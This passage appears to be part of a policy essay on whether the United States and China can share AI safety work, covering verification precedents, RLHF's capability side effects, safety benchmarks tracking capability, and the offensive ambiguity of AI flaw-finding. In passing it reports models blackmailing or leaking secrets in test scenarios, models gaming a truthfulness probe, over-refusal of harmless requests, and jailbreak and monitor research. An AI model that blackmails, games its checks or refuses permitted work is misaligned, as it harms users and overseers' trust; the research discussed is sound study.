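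The Joint Verification Experiment is a better match for verification research because the two sides worked together. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes this as a trial of seismic monitoring techniques for checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited the size of underground tests. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) recommend it as a model for the United States and China, which they expect would verify an AI agreement by tracking the use of computing power.

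The precedent is less encouraging because Washington and Moscow had already agreed on a limit. They signed the treaty in 1974, and their scientists spent 1988 working out how to check compliance with it. The United States and China have not agreed on any limit for frontier AI. Scientists could still begin designing verification tools early, so that a lack of tools does not hold up a later agreement, but they would not know what the tools will have to measure.

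The Open Skies treaty, signed in 1992, let members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. To address the fear of revealing too much, it allowed only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and the country below could inspect the aircraft before take-off or insist on supplying its own. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to AI checks that would confirm an agreed fact and nothing else. However, the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, and China never belonged to it. The sensor limits had solved a technical problem, but they could not keep the governments in the treaty once relations worsened.

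### Secrets inside the data centre

Verification may be riskier than it has been rated. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of a chip to design a tamper-resistant device that measures its activity. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count chips could also learn about weaknesses in the hardware and the security system that guards it. Bucknall and colleagues mention both problems and suggest mechanisms that work with any chip. They also suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws, so that neither side could build in a way to fake compliance.

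Open development is a good way to guard against backdoors, but inspectors would still learn the layout of the sites they visit. The risk is greater if Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right that great powers may attack one another's AI projects, because a verified list of data centres, with their locations and equipment, is then also a list of targets. China would probably worry about this more than the United States, because it has less computing power and any loss would matter more. A panel that included Chinese government scientists might have rated the exposure of sensitive information higher than the 22 Western researchers did.

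Remote checks would reveal less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes monitoring with zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. Its plan is otherwise hard on China, denying American adversaries the best chips and excluding them from an allied project to build frontier models because of the danger of espionage. Someone this wary of China still considers verification workable, which supports treating it separately from joint development.

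However, the tools are immature. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware checks on computing power as being at an early stage. They consider formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, badly inadequate for language models. A shared research programme would therefore start well before either country had tools it could rely on. One advantage of starting early is that a rival is more likely to trust a tool it helped design than one the other side hands over finished.

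### Standards as a national advantage

Protocols have the lowest ratings in the table, but a country can gain an advantage by writing the rules. Bucknall and colleagues discuss this under openings for harm, and still rate that risk as minimal because people drafting a protocol do not handle AI systems. They cite a World Trade Organization agreement that tells countries to use international standards in place of their own, to stop them favouring domestic companies. China, they write, has used the agreement to justify making foreign companies follow telecoms standards that suited Chinese interests and that Chinese organisations had largely pushed through. They regard such cases as exceptions and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

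The advantage would grow if countries attached penalties to the rules. In a 2024 statement issued in Venice and reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists suggested making market access conditional on meeting global safety standards. That would give companies a strong reason to comply, and each government a strong reason to fill the drafting committee with its own people. The complaints that Wong and Fedasiuk made about Chinese standards, and that Yao and Guo made about Anthropic's, would then apply to the safety protocols that are supposed to be easiest to share.

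A general standard for "trustworthy" models leaves a government a lot of room to write in its own politics or its own companies' methods. Drafters can reduce this problem by choosing narrower subjects, such as a form for reporting that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's computers, which gives little advantage to anyone.

RAND would limit cooperation more tightly than Bucknall and colleagues would. It thinks avoiding technical matters may be safer, since safety methods often have other uses, and it prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. It points out that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting. All three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it, while American officials were still debating how to design a scheme. Verification research is technical, so it falls outside the subjects RAND considers safer,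 and the two papers firmly agree only on protocols.

### Whether the easy work is worth doing

A harder objection is that rivals may be able to share safety work only when it makes little difference. Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation but say they did not study its benefits, so a government cannot use their ranking alone to choose a project.

In a hypothetical case, agreeing with a rival on the definition of an AI incident lowers by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that would harm both countries, and has no downside for either. Sharing a better method of controlling advanced models lowers that chance by 2 points, but it also helps the rival catch up, which the leading country considers as bad as adding 1.5 points. Sharing the method is riskier, but its net benefit to the leader is still larger, at 0.5 points against 0.1. A leader that valued its lead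 twice as highly would treat helping the rival as equivalent to adding 3 points, and would keep the method to itself.

Verification research is an awkward fit for the objection, and its value depends almost entirely on politics. A device that measures computing power does not make any model safer, and it is useless unless someone agrees to a limit. But if the two countries wanted a limit, the lack of a trusted way to check it could prevent an agreement, so this research might matter more than anything else on the list.

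The evidence on sharing protocols is more favorable than the objection implies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers had not adopted them. For sexual abuse images of children, the science is fairly mature, and the main obstacles are a lack of common standards, slow adoption and safeguards that people can remove. Shared protocols could help a good deal there.

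Shared standards would help much less against a loss of control. The Singapore report gives priority to evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and to ways of checking oversight that developers have handed to other AI systems. Researchers are still trying to invent these methods, so nobody can write them into a standard yet. Much of the work also belongs to the field that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share.

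### What unofficial dialogues have proposed

Much of the discussion takes place in Track II dialogues, meetings of experts who do not negotiate for their governments. The best known series on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in 2023. At the Venice meeting, participants singled out verification as a subject for joint work. In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese and international scientists signed a statement calling for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's account of that month's World AI Conference.

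The London meeting of April 2026 was more specific. In a statement published in Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the signatories warn that people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They want governments and companies to share signs of AI-assisted attacks across borders, and countries to coordinate compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. But they ask the leading AI countries to build their own domestic capacity to test models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. This division fits the four-risk framework well. Each country would keep its most sensitive tests to itself and tell the others about threats from criminals and terrorists, whom no government wants to help.

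In May, Singapore hosted the meeting behind the Singapore Consensus. The report lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all taking part as individuals. It goes further than Bucknall and colleagues, claiming that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", though elsewhere it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That exception may have to be large, since the report's priorities include harder tests of hacking ability and experiments in which researchers deliberately retrain open models to do harm. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) also includes testing methods in the exchange of best practices it proposes for the official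 talks.

There is less independent agreement among these groups than the number of statements suggests, because many of the same people wrote them. Bengio and Sören Mindermann helped write both the Bucknall paper and the Singapore report, which cites that paper in support. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford institute, where several of the paper's authors work, organised the London meeting. People who doubt that rivals should share anything are also less likely to attend such meetings. The statements show that respected scientists in both countries can agree on a list of shared dangers, but they are weak evidence that either government would accept the resulting projects.

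Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises four meetings on AI and international security that Chinese and European experts held in 2024 and 2025. Dong Ting, of the same Tsinghua centre, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere should work out together how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets or a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). She also thinks it naive to expect verification to remove all politics from technology, since somebody has to decide where to set the red lines and who supplies the test data.

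Such meetings have a longer track record in nuclear security. China and the United States opened a joint training and research centre outside Beijing in 2016. Official cooperation has since broken down, but experts from both countries met at the centre again in July 2026, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped organise the meeting. The experts have stayed in contact through years of worsening relations, but they have not been able to bring the governments back to official cooperation.

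## Can safety research be separated from capability research?

Safety research would worry a rival much less if it never made anyone's AI systems more capable. Some safety research, such as work on protecting models from theft, comes close to meeting that condition. But when OpenAI's alignment team used one of the most influential safety methods so far to make language models follow people's intentions, the models also became far more useful to paying customers.

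### How a safety method became a product

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text on web pages. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not teach it to answer questions. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a time-travelling frog, it produced more story assignments.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers had already tried it on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 for a wide range of tasks:

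1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if the first is higher by 1, it is about 73%.
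3. The language model answered new prompts, and an algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

Contractors preferred the answers of a small model trained this way, called InstructGPT, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time when the two models were the same size. That share fell to 71% when the researchers put examples of good answers into GPT-3's prompt, so GPT-3 already had some of the ability to give such answers. InstructGPT's last training step took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

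OpenAI's alignment team ran the project and hoped that RLHF would help people control systems more capable than themselves. It did bring some safety gains. In tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But training a model to follow instructions protects other people only if the user means well. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions too, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

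Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of safety work with a capability side effect, although standard tests would barely have shown one. InstructGPT, trained with RLHF, at first did worse than GPT-3 on several academic benchmarks, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of it by mixing some of the original training text into the last step of training. The model's large gain was in doing what customers asked. The method is attractive to a country short of advanced chips because it improves a model mainly by adding human labour instead of computing power.

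In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. People still disagree about how much of this success came from RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method at OpenAI, argued that training on good examples alone works nearly as well. He gave more credit to ChatGPT's conversational design, its easy public access and several years of progress in the underlying models. A critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference from earlier models, and guessed that ChatGPT had drawn roughly $10 billion of extra investment into AI.

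Christiano and his critic were closer than they first seemed. The critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the extra $10 billion was 2% to 5% of the total, a figure Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. No clean experiment can settle the matter. OpenAI had trained one earlier model on highly rated answers and its successor with RLHF, but the two may also have differed in their other training data.

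### Do safety scores simply follow capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked beyond a single method. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, which would let a company present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Their test had three stages:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as medicine, mathematics and common sense.
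2. They combined these into one capability score per model with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of benchmarks on which the models differ most. This one score accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. For each safety benchmark, they compared the ranking of the models by safety with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the two orders are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

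If a safety benchmark ranked four models in the same order as capability, except with the top two swapped, the correlation would be 80%. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at about 68% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at a similar level adds little new information. Ren and his co-authors treat a correlation below 40% as low.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability (higher scores mean safer) |
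|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 62% to 79% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Hard questions used in research on supervising AI | 78% to 89% |
| Coping with misleading or altered text | 46% to 82% |
| Bias | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks | −43% to −28% |
| Ethical behaviour in text adventure games | −50% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
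| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Small choices in how to measure something could also change the result. One example is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another always says 99% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. Yet the second does better on the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, with about 0.10 against 0.24, because the formula also rewards accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 96% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration alone had only a 20% correlation.

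These results show how safety scores change as models become more capable, but a rival wants to know how much safety work adds to capability. The two can be very different. More capable models do worse on the last test in the table because they know more about weapons, but removing that knowledge does not make a model more capable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point with GPT-5, which might count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design. A direct measurement would compare the same model with and without a safety method, as the InstructGPT experiment did.

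The correlations might also arise because newer models are both more capable and better trained for safety. A reader suggested this in response to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), an online summary of the work. The author who replied agreed that the correlations do not prove causation and might not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical first step in finding out which safety problems will remain as models improve.

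### What later studies found

Two years later, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined 56 benchmarks with 53 models and found much the same problem. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept. The relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour, so more capable models did worse on those tests. In one bias test, a model reads that Maria and John go to the gym together and has to answer which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

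Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests did not fit this pattern. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, which suggests that these tests measure how cautious a model is. Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, so they may have overstated how similar some of the benchmarks are.

The evidence on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, is less consistent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured models' capability with two tests of knowledge. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 (on a scale from −1 to 1) with success at customer-service tasks, but only 0.08 with resistance to jailbreaks. More capable models were also more likely to blackmail people or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and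 good behaviour was −0.44 among 21 models, but a weaker −0.16 among 40 models.

Another apparent trade-off, between two safety benchmarks, had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but almost none across 18. This is a good reason to be cautious about the moderate correlations in *Safetywashing*, which also come from a fairly small group of models. Its strongest correlations are less likely to disappear in a larger sample.

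Other studies differ on whether more capable models are safer. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger models in the DeepSeek and Qwen-3 families were generally safer, though beyond a certain level of capability they could become too eager to help. Several agent benchmarks reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) suggest that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is about human rights in everyday situations, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety.

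Part of the disagreement probably comes from scores that combine safety with competence. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) measures the two separately in models that plan a robot's actions, then multiplies the share of plans that would work by a measure of the model's intention to act safely. Between a small Llama model and one more than 100 times larger, the share of workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while safety intention rose only from 41% to 52%. The product rose from 0.2% to about 27%, but it would have reached 22% even if safety intention had not improved.

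The agent studies mostly suggest that greater capability does not by itself make agents safer, so separate safety research is needed. How much that research helps a rival varies from field to field.

### What each field offers a rival

The evidence on how safety work affects capabilities is uneven, so the comparison below is a rough judgement. For interpretability and the protection of model weights, it is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

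| Field | What the results could give a rival | What trained staff could add | Likely capability side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on human feedback** | A cheap way to make models more useful | Skill in choosing contractors and writing their instructions | Large |
| **Oversight** | Better feedback for training on difficult tasks | Experience of which kinds of feedback a model learns to exploit | Potentially large |
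| **Reliability** | Systems fit for uses where errors are costly | Knowledge of common failures and how to fix them | Moderate to large |
| **Dangerous-capability evaluations** | Ways to get a model's best performance, and a score to aim for | Practical tricks that published tests leave out | Small to moderate |
| **Interpretability** | Tools for finding faults in its own models | Familiarity with how another developer's models work inside | Uncertain |
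| **Safeguards against misuse** | Protection for its own models, or clues for defeating others' | Knowledge of which attacks still work | Small |
| **Protection of model weights** | Models that are harder to steal | Knowledge of weak points in the former employer's defences | Very small |

The methods testers use to draw out a model's best performance in dangerous-capability evaluations, such as telling it to think step by step, can also improve the model, although testing alone does not. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably conclude that the model cannot do the task, while one who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success. If the tester also has a program that recognises a correct result, combining it with the ten attempts makes a system that completes the task 65% of the time.

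The same test can also serve opposite purposes. A safety researcher who has tried to remove weapons knowledge from a model hopes for a low score on a weapons benchmark, while a weapons programme would hope for a high one. Bucknall and colleagues think that evaluations are unlikely to advance the frontier directly, but that developers may compete for high scores on a hard new test. Such competition could be useful if the test measures safe behaviour. They also mention early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private, which would let rivals compare results while revealing less.

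Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Ren and colleagues left it out of their analysis because it had no well-established benchmarks. A tool that shows why a model gave a wrong answer can help a developer correct both deception and arithmetic errors.

Developers could go further and use such a tool in training. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one commenter imagined rewarding a model whenever a probe of its internal activity indicated that it was being truthful. The commenter expected the model to learn to satisfy the probe and become harder to understand. This is only a thought experiment, but it suggests that using an interpretability tool to improve a model could also ruin the tool for safety work.

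**Oversight.** Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge, for example by having other AI systems help check it. This field may have the largest side effects on capabilities, because a good way to judge answers is also a good way to train a model to produce them, as the reward model in RLHF shows. Ren and his co-authors complain that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, which mainly improves its mathematics.

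Defenders of the field reply that people cannot control systems smarter than themselves without some method of this kind. That can be true even if the side effects are large. Some oversight work is narrower, such as testing monitors that watch an AI agent and raise an alarm. Bucknall and his co-authors think rivals could test such monitors together without the risks of testing the models themselves.

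A more reliable model is safer for a hospital and more useful to an army. InstructGPT makes things up less often when summarising texts, which would help an intelligence agency with intercepted documents as much as a lawyer with contracts. An image system that can't be fooled by small changes to a picture would be better at recognising both road signs and military targets. Ren's group mentions the argument that self-driving cars aren't more widely used because they are unreliable, which implies that making them reliable would amount to a new capability. Much the same applies to autonomous weapons, which armed forces have been reluctant to use because of their errors.

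In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) regard advanced AI systems as mostly neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions. They think the way people develop, use and control a system determines which it serves. If they are right, a developer cannot make a general-purpose model more reliable only for harmless uses, but can limit who has access to it.

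### Work that adds little capability

Safeguards against misuse provide the best evidence that some safety work can be separated from capability research. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared how much models knew about dangerous biology with how often they refused dangerous requests, and concluded that the two may be independent. If so, a developer can make a model refuse more often without teaching it more biology. A rival that copied the method would mainly gain protection against its own criminals and terrorists, which other countries should welcome.

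Work on safeguards does little to advance capabilities directly, but its commercial effect may be larger. A company that trusts its filters may release a powerful model it would otherwise have held back, and use the income to build the next one. A model's owner can also remove the safeguards for its own army or intelligence service.

Protecting model weights adds even less to what a model can do. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest joint standards for secure hardware and cryptography, with each developer keeping its actual defences secret. But such standards would protect a rival's models from everyone, including the intelligence services of the country that helped write the standards. An American official might therefore object to sharing this work with China even though it would not make any Chinese model more capable.

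Researchers can also choose projects by their side effects on capability. Ren and colleagues want researchers to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability and to concentrate on problems that greater capability alone will not solve. They warn against relying on intuition to identify these problems. For instance, people make similar arguments for studying altered text and jailbreaks, but only the scores on altered text rose with capability.

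Even with good measurements, researchers would have to agree on how much a side effect matters. Suppose one project lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points but brings dangerous AI forward by three weeks. Another lowers the chance by 1 point, with only two days of acceleration. The second project is better only if each week of acceleration adds more than about 0.37 points of risk. Someone who thinks a week hardly matters, as Christiano seems to, will choose the first.

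Complete separation may not be desirable. The ideal, according to adamk and colleagues, would be to find training methods that improve as many safety properties as possible along with capability. Developers racing ahead would then make their models safer whether or not they cared about safety. A rival would have reason to welcome such methods but might be unable to adopt them without also making its models more capable.

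### What moves with people

Published papers contain only part of what researchers know. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets out the steps of RLHF and even reports a fix for lower scores on academic tests that did not work well. But the method depended on choosing contractors who could recognise sensitive prompts, writing clear instructions for them and settling difficult cases in a shared chat room. Even then, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Someone who had done this work could save a new employer months of trial and error.

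Researchers who work on safety methods do change employers. When the InstructGPT paper appeared, Amanda Askell had already left OpenAI for Anthropic, and Christiano had gone to the non-profit Alignment Research Center. Christiano's critic said that Anthropic was the only other frontier developer to have set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI. These moves were within one country, but they show how quickly expertise in a safety method can help start a competitor.

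Expertise also crosses borders. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, partly to gain access to local talent. Its first director, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded 01.AI, a leading Chinese AI company. In 2015 a team at the laboratory led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI worldwide. Bucknall and colleagues use the laboratory as an example of cooperation between the two countries' industries. The laboratory did capability research, but safety researchers learn many of the same skills, so a government that worries about capability researchers has reason to worry about safety researchers too.

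Preventing safety researchers from working abroad would also have a drawback. They take their caution with them as well as their technical skill, and a rival laboratory with experienced testers is more likely to notice that its model is dangerous. How a researcher's move affects their home government's interests depends on their field. An engineer who knows how a company guards its model weights could seriously harm that company by joining a competitor, but an expert on jailbreaks might make the competitor's models safer for everyone.

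### When AI systems do the research

Safety research becomes harder to separate from capability research as AI systems take over more of the work. Designing an experiment, writing the code and interpreting the results require much the same skills whether the aim is a safer model or a more capable one. The priorities in the Singapore report include checking the oversight that developers have handed to AI systems. An AI system skilled enough to do this checking could probably also help to improve the systems it checks.

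Suppose a laboratory's AI systems run 1,000 experiments a week, 300 on safety and 700 on capabilities. If the laboratory moves the 300 to capability research, it increases that research by 43%. Human safety researchers would need time to learn a new subject, and some would refuse or resign. With AI systems, the laboratory might only have to change their instructions. A large automated safety programme is therefore also reserve capacity for capability research, even if nobody intends to use it that way.

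Poor benchmarks could make the problem worse without any such decision. The easiest way for an AI system to raise a model's truthfulness score may be to make the model more knowledgeable in general, since that benchmark had an 81% correlation with capability. In 2024, adamk and colleagues warned that safety researchers might have little computing power during a period of rapid automated research, and should not waste it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent.

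A laboratory can still publish some safety findings while keeping the systems that produced them private. For example, if its AI systems find a weakness in a common safeguard, it can publish the weakness and the fix. OpenAI could not have shared its RLHF research this way, because the result of that research was the training method itself.

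## Can a rival tell defensive AI work from offensive work?

When a laboratory publishes a fix for a weakness but keeps the AI system that found it private, a rival can check the fix but cannot see what else the system is doing. Governments faced a similar problem decades ago with missile shields and vaccine research. They tried to distinguish defence from attack in treaties, which worked much better for radars than for biological agents.

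### Missile shields and germ bombs

Missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first. In a simple example, two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one also has 100 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of stopping a warhead. If the rival attacks first with all its warheads, about 920 get through, so the interceptors make little difference. If the country with interceptors attacks first and destroys 90% of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to fire back, and about 20 get through. This danger was not obvious to everyone, and in 1967 the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin argued that systems for saving lives could hardly be a cause of the arms race.

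The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Radars were harder to limit, because the same kind of large radar can give warning of an attack or guide interceptors. The treaty therefore required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. In 1983 American analysts spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far inland and pointing across Soviet territory. They could tell from its location and direction that it broke this rule, without knowing what its operators intended. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it violated the treaty.

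Biological defence has no equivalent of that rule. The Biological Weapons Convention, also of 1972, bans germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Vaccine researchers and weapons makers may grow the same bacteria, so whether the convention allows the work depends largely on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made medicines. Many Soviet scientists assumed that America had broken its 1969 promise to give up its own germ weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, toured American sites in December 1991 and concluded that the American programme had ended. According to his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), officials in Moscow still wanted a report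 to the contrary.

Claims that American germ research was defensive became harder to believe in September 2001, when Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad disclosed three secret projects in the *New York Times*. The CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without real germs. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do it unnoticed. Defence intelligence officials planned to reproduce a Russian strain of anthrax to find out whether the American vaccine worked against it.

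Officials described all three projects as defensive, and they probably were. But government lawyers disagreed on whether the bomblet was legal, and about six weeks earlier the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections. If inspectors had found the same projects in Iraq, Washington would very likely have called them a weapons programme.

### Entering a network to defend it

Defending a computer network may require breaking into someone else's. Ben Buchanan argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that governments enter one another's networks for both defensive and offensive reasons, and that the intrusions look the same to the victim.

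A government that wants to be able to attack in a crisis has to prepare in peacetime, because its hackers need time to get into a network, learn how it works and install their tools. A government that wants only to protect itself also has a reason to break into a rival's networks, because it can learn which tools the rival has and whom it plans to attack. According to leaked documents, Chinese hackers had been stealing from the American military, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both spies on foreign communications and protects American government systems, got into the computers the hackers were working from. The agency used what it learned about their methods and targets to improve American defences.

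Someone who discovers such an intruder sees a foreign program with access to the network and little sign of its purpose. Even a victim who guesses the purpose correctly may still be in danger, because the intruder can use the same access to cause damage later if its orders change. Jervis hoped that peaceful states could recognise each other by the weapons they chose. Buchanan thinks this works badly in cyberspace because the early steps of defensive and offensive operations are so similar. The radar at Krasnoyarsk stood in the open for years, but a government usually finds an intrusion suddenly and has to judge it from partial evidence.

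### The flaws that Mythos found

AI makes it much cheaper to find the software flaws that intruders exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at this for general release, and gave it to organisations that could fix the flaws it found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. It says that more than 40 other organisations got access, and that Anthropic would pay for up to $100 million of use.

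By then the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 such flaws by June, when the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding flaws to its general ability to understand and change complex software, so the company could not easily have built the same model without that skill.

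Defenders and attackers both need to know where a flaw is and how someone could exploit it. Their work differs only afterwards, when the finder either reports the flaw to the software's maker or keeps it secret. Repairs also take time, and Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws has become the bottleneck. If the partners had a list of 10,000 flaws and fixed 100 a week, half would still be open after 50 weeks, and anyone with a copy of the list could use them. Once a repair is published, attackers can also compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what the flaw was, and target people who have not yet updated.

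Chinese users benefit from many of the repairs, since they run much of the same software and can install the same updates. But the partners learn about the flaws first. For a while, American organisations could have well-protected systems at home and know about holes in systems abroad, which is the combination that made missile shields frightening.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the American government uses AI to find software flaws for attack as well as defense. *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Hacked the NSA’s Most Sensitive Systems ‘in Hours’* (2026) says the NSA was an early tester of the model and reportedly found several flaws in its own systems. That is a defensive use, but the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and the American government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw or keep it for its own operations. China's handling of flaws is similarly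 ambiguous. Since 2021 it has required software makers to tell the industry ministry about flaws within 48 hours, and Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso concluded in *Sleight of Hand* (2023) that China's main intelligence ministry sees them.

A programme with a good record of repairs could still be doing offensive work. It might find 10,000 flaws, repair 9,950 and secretly keep 50 for spying. Fifty good flaws would be plenty for an intelligence agency, but a rival that independently found 100 of the 10,000 would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of the 50. If it did find one, it could not be sure that the flaw wasn't still waiting to be repaired.

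### How people in China reacted

Early Chinese commentary was less hostile than the later official reaction. In April, ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated articles by writers who mostly accepted Anthropic's description of the model and showed some grudging respect. One technology writer defended the decision not to release it publicly. An anonymous security researcher thought it made sense to let big companies check their systems before attackers had similar tools. A more cynical writer joked that Anthropic could collect protection money from any company that shared its values.

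Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried more about being left out. They pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use a lot of the open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws, but Chinese security companies could not get the details and would have to look for the flaws themselves. So they expected Chinese systems to stay vulnerable for longer. This somewhat overstates the problem when developers publish their fixes, but it is fair for the period before publication and for software that only Chinese organisations maintain.

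By June, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, had presented a flaw-finding tool that he called "China's version of Mythos", along with a second tool for automated defence. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he complained of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan Chinese systems with a model that Chinese companies were not allowed to use. He estimated that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind in basic capability, but said China could not wait for them to catch up. 360 said the flaw-finding tool had found 3,432 flaws, 105 of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed.

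Zhou called AI that finds flaws a national strategic asset, both for protecting infrastructure and for gaining an offensive advantage. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that he compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon and said a Chinese equivalent would give the country a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability". This closely fits what a security dilemma predicts. An American company started a programme to repair software, and a Chinese company responded with a tool it openly described as partly a weapon. However, Zhou sells security products, so he had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat, and 360 might have built the tool even without the American programme.

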